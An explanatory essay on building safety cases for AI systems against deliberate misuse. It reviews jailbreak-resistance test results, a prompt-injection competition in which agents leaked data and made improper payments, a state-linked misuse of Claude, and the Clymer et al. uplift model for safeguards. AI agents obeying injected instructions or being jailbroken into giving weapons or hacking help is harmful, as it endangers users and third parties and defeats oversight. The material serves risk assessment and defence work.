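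In the security part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, Bloomfield and colleagues say that treating safety and security separately is "no longer feasible". They tried a combined analysis on a research vehicle using a hazard and operability study (Hazop), in which a team asks what would happen if each flow of data between components were missing, late or wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues added malicious acts to the possible causes. They assumed the attackers would be experts, because anyone can buy a car once it is on sale and practise attacking it.

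They concluded that attackers who could change the inputs or outputs of the machine learning components were a credible threat to those components. One of their recommendations was to check that the camera feed is live and the picture good. That would catch a broken or disconnected camera, but a feed showing an altered sign would probably pass, since the camera is working and the picture is sharp. The Hazop team also has to ask whether somebody could have arranged the scene in front of the camera.

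### How long language models hold out

Much of the best public evidence on jailbreaks comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's December 2025 report as its first public overview of two years of testing.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. A universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests. With these jailbreaks, the testers got answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

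The institute measures resistance by how long its experts need to find such a jailbreak. Xander Davies, who works there, gave further figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

| System and type of request | Expert time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Another leading model, released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
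| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |

The rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours is real progress. The testers got past the first model with a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. But the comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. The last two rows show that a developer can protect a model well against one kind of request and leave it weak against others.

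Models are even easier to misuse when their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to the summary of the talk, these models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, though Davies gives no further breakdown there. Users can easily remove the safeguards from their own copies, and the developer can't repair a copy it no longer controls.

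More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. The test scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

The same competition, held in 2025 with the security company Gray Swan AI, provides some of the best evidence on prompt injection. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing private data or making improper payments. Only about 3% of the attempts worked (roughly 60,000), but for most of the forbidden actions, nearly all the agents broke the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

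Results from 2026 again show better defences but continuing weaknesses. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies use its findings to strengthen their systems. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

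Later models resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

But attackers can keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Against the older model, two attempts would give a 65% chance. In practice the attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that look for abuse and teams that act against attackers, so it might well close the account before the eighth attempt. The hours of expert effort an attack takes are a better guide for a safety case than a refusal rate, because they account for repeated attempts.

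A report summary on the blog barnoldlaw (2026) says that criminal groups and attackers associated with states are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported one such case, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Claude had done most of the work. The attackers had got past the safeguards as users, through what they wrote to the model, without breaking into Anthropic or exploiting a failed component.

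### What random tests miss

A rare flaw can be almost harmless in ordinary use and still be valuable to an attacker. Suppose that one input in a million makes a system do something dangerous, and that testers try 10,000 inputs chosen at random from ordinary use. The probability that they miss the flaw is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 = 0.99.

They will therefore see no failures 99 times out of 100. By the rule of three, they can then be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in about 3,300 inputs, but only for inputs that resemble the ones they tested.

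An attacker looks for the flaw on purpose. Even one who guesses at random, making one automated attempt per second, will find it in about 12 days on average. Most will find it sooner, because they can learn from each response. If this raises the chance of success to one in 1,000 per attempt, the average search takes about 17 minutes.

Once attackers have found the flaw, they can use it again and tell other people. Suppose the flaw causes one failure per million ordinary inputs, and the system handles 10 million of these a day. About ten failures a day then happen by chance, mostly to people who have no use for the dangerous result. If 1,000 people learn how to trigger the flaw and each does so ten times a day, they will cause 10,000 more failures a day deliberately, even though the system and its failure rate on ordinary inputs haven't changed.

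Sharing a jailbreak also reduces the effort needed per attacker. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of expert work per user. The developer of a closed model can fix the flaw after learning of it, so how many people can use the jailbreak depends partly on how quickly the developer finds out.

Driving millions of miles past ordinary stop signs provides good evidence about how a fleet's cars handle rain, dirt and fading, but very little about how they handle signs designed to be misread.

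Testers can do better by searching for flaws as an attacker would, as the UK institute's experts do. They can then report, for example, that "our experts needed seven hours", which is more like the security levels in IEC 62443 than a failure rate. If the experts find nothing, the significance of that result depends on how long they searched and how good they were. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related point about the company's tests of whether a model behaves as intended, warning in a change log that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

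Older safety cases needed such searches less. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional safety cases rely on known failure modes and on components that respond to the same input in the same way. Developers of large AI models discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and its behaviour varies with the wording of a prompt. Lee and colleagues give prompt injection as an example of behaviour that appears only when people test a model under realistic conditions. A list of failure modes written at the design stage would therefore be incomplete even if it covered deliberate attacks.

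### Why public AI systems are different

These results support a strong argument against leaving attackers out of the safety case for an AI model that anyone can use. Attacks on such a model are foreseeable. If it has 100 million users and only one in 100,000 is malicious, it has 1,000 malicious users. WASH-1400 could say that there was no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage, but a company with a popular chatbot can be practically certain that somebody is trying to misuse it this week.

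The usual second argument, that a security team keeps attackers out, only partly applies here. A security team can protect the company's servers and stop people from stealing the model, but it can't keep malicious users out of a public service in advance, because most of them look like any other customer until they do something suspicious. The main defence is often how the model responds to a hostile request, which is a property of the product whose safety the company is trying to show.

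For some kinds of harm, nearly all the risk also comes from malicious users. When American analysts left sabotage out of their reactor calculations, they still had broken pipes, failed pumps and human error to study. But if a company leaves malicious users out of an argument about whether its model helps people make biological weapons, very little risk remains to assess, because an honest user who comes across such information is unlikely to build a weapon.

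The argument doesn't apply equally to every harm. A chatbot can give bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith, and a company could sensibly write a separate safety case about that. But its top claim would have to be that the chatbot is acceptably safe for honest users, which is much weaker than claiming it is acceptably safe to release. Even then, the company would have to consider prompt injection if the chatbot reads web pages, because a stranger can plant advice there that the chatbot passes on to an honest user.

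### Where the exclusion might still hold

Leaving deliberate attack out of an AI safety case is sound if another argument covers attack and the two arguments fit together. Defenders of the exclusion can point to several situations where this might be true.

One is a model that only vetted people may use. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved cyber defence organisations and security researchers a less restricted version of GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet. Vetting recreates something like a perimeter. Suppose one person in 100,000 is malicious, 10,000 people apply for access, and the checks catch nine out of ten malicious applicants. The expected number of malicious users is then 0.01, compared with 1,000 for the public model described above.

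Vetting users is a good answer to worries about jailbreaks, provided that somebody has tested the vetting and considered stolen accounts and dishonest employees. Each attacker who does get in can do more harm, because the model has fewer restrictions. Vetting is much weaker against prompt injection, because it doesn't check what the model reads. Daybreak's users analyse malware, for instance, so their model has to read material written by attackers. A safety case that relies on vetting should therefore exclude only attacks by users, and should still cover hostile documents.

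Leaving out deliberate attack is easier to defend in closed industrial settings. If a camera inside a locked factory checks parts on a conveyor belt, and no one outside can choose what it sees, an attacker would have to get into the building or the network. The security team can then make much the same argument about access as it would for the boiler's controls. The safety case can leave out hostile images, as long as it records that assumption and somebody checks it. That decision would need reconsidering if the factory began to accept parts from unknown suppliers or used a model that another company could update over the internet. Lee and colleagues note that such updates can happen without the system owner's control.

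Some settings are more open to attack than they look. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) used a driverless regional train, whose software has to find the track in camera images, to illustrate a method for building AI safety cases. They required the software to cope with natural disturbances such as fog and dust on the lens, but excluded images altered to deceive it. They did so because the likelihood of such an attack was "negligibly small" according to the risk analysis, and because researchers disagreed about whether testing and strengthening models against it was worthwhile.

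Schnitzer and colleagues are unusually open about excluding deliberate attack, because the exclusion appears as a goal in the safety case with its own supporting argument. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the railway has to approve that argument, but nobody on the team is required to know about security. Schnitzer and colleagues give no figures for the likelihood of an attack. They also say that the train runs in an open environment, where anyone might put up a picture beside the line.

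The risk may still be low. Somebody who wants to derail a train can more easily put an obstacle on the track, and an attacker would have to place an altered image at every spot where it was meant to work, whereas a radio attack could disable a whole fleet. A safety case could make that argument explicitly and let a security specialist check it. Currently, the exclusion relies on the kind of estimate that nuclear analysts said for years they could not make.

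A third defence is that some models are too weak to be worth attacking. If a model has no useful information about weapons, a jailbreak can't extract any. This is a sound reason to omit arguments about safeguards from a safety case, but it doesn't really exclude deliberate attack. The company still has to claim that malicious users would gain nothing important, and to test that claim with the safeguards removed and with the tools an attacker might add.

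The defence no longer works for the leading models. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background who used such models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. The defence also applies only to harm caused by information. Software that reads road signs contains no information about weapons, and an AI office assistant with access to a bank account may be quite bad at chemistry, but both can still do damage through what they control if somebody gives them deceptive inputs.

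Lastly, companies can leave deliberate attacks to a separate security team. This has worked reasonably well in other industries when the security team could keep attackers away from the system, and specialists in hostile inputs often know more about them than safety engineers do. It can also work for public AI systems, but only if the security team writes an argument about what happens after a hostile input arrives. If that team's argument covers only passwords, servers and stolen weights, and the safety case assumes honest inputs, neither covers hostile inputs.

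The safety team also needs to tell the security team which outputs or actions would be dangerous, and the security team needs to tell the safety team about new jailbreaks that make them possible. Otherwise, the safety team may show that an agent makes payments correctly and the security team may show that nobody can steal its password, while neither has tested what the agent does when a stranger's email tells it to transfer money.

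## A safety case for AI safeguards against malicious users

The developer of a public chatbot needs an argument about what happens when malicious users try to misuse it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer. The paper describes no real model, and its figures are placeholders that show how the argument would work. A misuse safety case argues that the risk from malicious users is acceptably low. Nearly all of its claims are therefore about attackers from the start, whereas the infusion pump example of 2013 added attackers to an argument about safety.

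### Unable to help, or prevented from helping

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two arguments that Google DeepMind could make about misuse. The first is that a model lacks the ability to help anyone cause severe harm. If the model has that ability, the company has to argue that its mitigations, such as refusal training and monitoring, keep malicious users from accessing that ability.

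The inability argument is simpler, because it doesn't depend on any safeguard working. But the developer can't ask amateurs to build a biological weapon and see whether they succeed, so it has to use substitutes, such as an exam on how to make a pathogen. Testers may also fail to draw out everything the model can do. Shah and colleagues cite work that improved performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques such as giving the model tools and having it reason step by step. A model that fails a test at release might therefore pass it a year later with the same weights.

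Clymer and colleagues assume that the inability argument fails, meaning that the assistant would give attackers meaningful help if it had no safeguards. Shah and colleagues had written that red teams, people who attack a system to test it, could measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research was needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to relate the two.

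### The claims

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase the expected harm of some large-scale kind above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold and the unit, which might be deaths or dollars per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- If the developer keeps its safeguards in place and follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
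- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

A "novice" here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice who spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm has made one "attempt".

The hypothetical developer has six safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, and runs classifiers, which are separate AI models that block harmful questions and answers. It bans suspicious accounts and reports the worst to the police. It pays people who report jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

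### Measuring the effort

To measure how much these safeguards slow attackers down, the developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps an attacker would take to cause harm. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them.

The red team then tries to get answers, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as one from an assistant without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many of their requests had been fulfilled after a given number of hours.

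The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team works out how large this penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

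### From effort to expected harm

The next step is an "uplift model". The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes uplift as how far a response moves somebody towards an outcome they could not otherwise have reached, or not as quickly or reliably. Clymer and colleagues estimate it from the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below the threshold. (The printed equation for the world without the assistant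 uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, which looks like a misprint.)

The red team's results change the curve p(t). If an attacker needs r answers and can use Q of them a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, so

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

An attacker therefore reaches the same chance of success, but later, and many may give up before then.

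Suppose, with invented figures, that every attacker spends 100 days and can use three answers a day. Getting 120 answers takes 40 days of ordinary work, and evading the safeguards takes another 60. The attacker then has the same chance of success after 100 days as somebody with an unsafeguarded assistant has after 40. With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the results might be:

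| Situation | Chance of success after 100 days | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | $200 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.4% | $40 million |

The uplift is $30 million a year. If the threshold is $50 million, the developer can release the assistant with safeguards but not without them.

The formula can be misleading when the safeguards are very strong. If evading them took 98 of the 100 days, the attacker would get only two days' worth of progress, and might appear to do worse than somebody with no assistant. A sensible attacker would stop using it, but Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests. A false reduction in risk from impatient attackers could therefore offset a real increase from patient ones. The developer could avoid this by never setting the estimated chance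 of success below the figure for no assistant.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Developers can allow for the uncertainty with cautious estimates, but estimates that are too cautious would raise false alarms and burden them unnecessarily. The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on the paper, presents the method in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible way to connect test results to release decisions.

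### Keeping the estimate current

The developer follows three policies. It tests the assistant before release and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is heading over the threshold, the developer corrects this within a month, by restricting access if necessary.

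Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month response time is arbitrary. To see whether a month would be fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because an attempt takes time even with the assistant's full help. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore have two months to notice the problem.

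### Whether testers resemble attackers

The argument requires the average red teamer to be more capable than the average novice attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and drop the weakest performers. The contractors could not own shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer to find nothing. They would have at least the resources of a novice, including money to buy jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort.

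Even so, comparing averages can be misleading, because one person's discovery can help everyone else. Suppose 20 testers each have a one in 100 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and 50,000 members of the public each have a one in 10,000 chance. The chance that at least one tester finds it is

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18,

while the chance that at least one member of the public finds it is over 99%. The testers are a hundred times better individually and will still probably miss it.

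Clymer and colleagues expect this, so their testing continues after release. They point out that people who find and share jailbreaks may not intend to misuse them. Monitoring the internet should work well for finding jailbreaks that people post or sell, but a small group could keep one secret.

The assumption that a novice can use only a few answers a day is also weak. In the example, experts put the limit at three, so the red team can fulfil only three requests before the developer patches the assistant. But an attacker who expects a patch tomorrow can ask all 120 questions today, which takes two hours at one a minute, and save the answers. The assumption is more reasonable if attackers can't know what to ask until an earlier step has gone wrong.

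### How many attackers, and which ones

The uplift model multiplies everything else by the number of attempts per year. In the invented example, 20 attempts instead of ten would double the uplift to $60 million and put it over the threshold. Clymer and colleagues give no figure for the number of attempts and leave it to experts in the threat. Reactor risk calculations excluded sabotage because of this same quantity, the frequency of attack.

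The developer can instead work out how many attempts would change its decision, as with the security barrier at a reactor. In the example, each attempt adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $3 million, so the risk reaches the threshold at about 17 attempts a year.

AI companies also have better information than reactor owners, because they can see what users ask. Anthropic (2026) reported malicious operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Such reports give a minimum count of attackers, since nobody can count those who escaped notice.

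The five biological cases in the report also raise doubts about the focus on novices, because they involved researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. McPhillips reported for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had got round blocks on their regions and hidden the purpose of their work. The research was dual-use, meaning it could have had legitimate purposes, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But a trained biologist may need ten answers where a novice needs 120, and would then spend much less time evading safeguards.

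Clymer and colleagues exclude expert users in their first supporting claim, which rests on how experts interpret tests of the model's abilities. A developer could reasonably argue that expert users gain little from the assistant, but it would need evidence from experts.

### How fast a jailbreak spreads

The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt to cause harm. This may be optimistic, because a jailbreak that makes the news could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The period would then be shorter than three months.

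The argument also doesn't work for some fast attacks. Acting within a month may be soon enough if an attacker still needs many months of laboratory work, but not if a few answers let them attack the same afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast attacks as an open question.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers may struggle to find and fix jailbreaks in the way the argument requires. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, refer to research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If there are that many, patching one may not slow attackers much.

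Reports may not reach the right people either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern such weapons, but their programmes require secrecy agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements hide how quickly companies fix problems, so an outsider can't check a claim like "within one month". Both look for jailbreaks or lead people who do, so they would benefit from better terms, but their account of the rules is specific enough for companies to rebut if it is wrong.

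Restricting access can be much faster than fixing the safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for hacking. Anthropic later restored access for all users and published a list of hacking uses that its classifiers should block, along with a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

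Automated testing may help developers notice jailbreaks sooner. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bounty programmes, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers.

### Stolen weights, insiders and later changes

The claim that the safeguards will stay in place has the least support. To support it, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own policies and state that nobody outside the developer "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". This resembles the "no unauthorised access" assumption in the boiler example.

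Somebody who steals the weights can run the model without classifiers, identity checks or bans, and can train it to stop refusing. A novice with $30,000 is unlikely to be able to steal them. But a foreign intelligence service might, and novices could use the model if the thieves sold or leaked it. The statement also doesn't cover insiders, such as an employee who copies the weights or switches off a classifier for a friend's account.

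Shah and colleagues treat model theft as a security problem with its own measures. They would limit each employee's access to what the job requires and watch for unusual use. They also suggest hardware that keeps the model encrypted while it runs, though this is easier to arrange when the model is answering users than when it is being trained. A thief may not have to break in, because researchers have recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design by sending it ordinary queries. A misuse safety case could leave theft to a separate security argument, provided the two fit together.

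Safeguards can also be missing because of a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its platforms for human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which handled around 133 million exchanges. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The safeguards were missing without anyone trying to remove them, and a red team that tested only the public service would not have found the gap.

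Other changes after release can weaken the argument. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, and Shah and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on even harmless-looking data can remove safeguards. New tools can also make the same model more capable. Under the example's policies, the developer keeps testing its safeguards after release but tests for dangerous abilities only before release, so its estimate of what the assistant can do without safeguards may become outdated. Clymer and colleagues say in their conclusion that developers must keep revisiting their assumptions.

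### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the argument no longer applies. Users run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't see their requests, block answers or ban accounts. Of the six safeguards, only refusal training comes with the model, and users can remove it. In the uplift model, the time needed to evade the safeguards falls almost to zero, and the risk rises to that of an assistant without safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes such models as largely lacking safeguards at the point of use.

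The developer of an open model therefore has to rely mainly on the inability argument. It could also argue that the model makes society better at resisting attacks, for example by helping defenders repair software. Clymer and colleagues leave that argument out of their example.

Removing dangerous material before training is one measure that does stay with the model. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to TechInformed, British and American government testers had found that refusals did not stop its predecessor, Kimi K3, from attempting offensive hacking. For the new model, Moonshot removed material related to cyber attacks from both the training text and the practice tasks, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

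Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker using the released version could still complete more than twice as many tasks as with Kimi K3.

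These figures can't support a claim that the model is unable to help hackers. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing open weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking. By its own count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek had scored 85.7%, so an attacker could already download something slightly better. This is a claim about uplift compared with other available models. If every company measures itself against the others, such a claim may be true of each release while the abilities available to attackers keep growing.

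Attackers may also be able to restore the missing skills by training the model on hacking material. Ideally, Shah and colleagues say, restoring an ability would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Before publishing the weights, a developer that relies on filtering should therefore test how easily someone could undo it.

### The criticism from safety engineers

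In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York criticise recent safety cases for advanced AI as a whole, listing Clymer and colleagues' paper as one example. They object that these arguments are called safety cases but mostly concern a finished model at the time of release. In other industries, a safety case covers the whole life of a system, starting with its design. An aircraft, for example, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

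The York researchers warn that an argument written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves what a company has already decided to do. They see their doubts as close to those of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

Part of this criticism fits the misuse case well. Clymer and colleagues take a model with dangerous abilities as given and ask whether safeguards can contain it, so their argument doesn't require a developer to ask whether the model needed those abilities. The York researchers suggest changing the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, much as Moonshot did for hacking. They also criticise another paper for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. The misuse case has a similar weakness, because several of its branches end in "expert assessment"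 without explaining how the experts would reach their conclusions.

The criticism applies less well to the rest of the misuse case, since two of its three policies cover what the developer does after release. The misuse case is closer to a living document than many industrial safety cases, which engineers may not reopen for years.

The York researchers also recommend the British principle of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, which would change the top claim. In the invented example, the developer may stop once the uplift is below $50 million. Under the British principle, it would still have to adopt a safeguard that cost $1 million and prevented $10 million of expected damage.

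### What developers publish and what Europe asks for

Developers' reports contain many of the same parts. In its 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic set a standard of robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" its models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and listed seven criteria for meeting it. The report covers red-teaming, how quickly the company responds to jailbreaks, and a preliminary trial of how much uplift people got with a recently discovered jailbreak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also included the security of the model's weights among its measures against chemical and biological misuse. Clymer and colleagues give weight security only a sentence.

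Other companies explain less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 11% for risk modelling. That developer's framework mentioned "uplift" to malicious actors but did not explain, step by step, how uplift would lead to harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Without those details, outsiders can't put a company's results into their own uplift model.

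The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explicitly addresses malicious users. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Their testers must be able to get as much out of a model as realistic attackers could. The code also covers some of what Clymer and colleagues assume, because it requires these developers to specify which attackers, including insiders, their security measures should stop.

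Before release, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. This is very close to a safety case with its assumptions written down. But the code exempts a model from the security commitments if a more capable one is already available to download. This exemption is reasonable for each model on its own, but it has the same drawback as Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek. Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply with the code.
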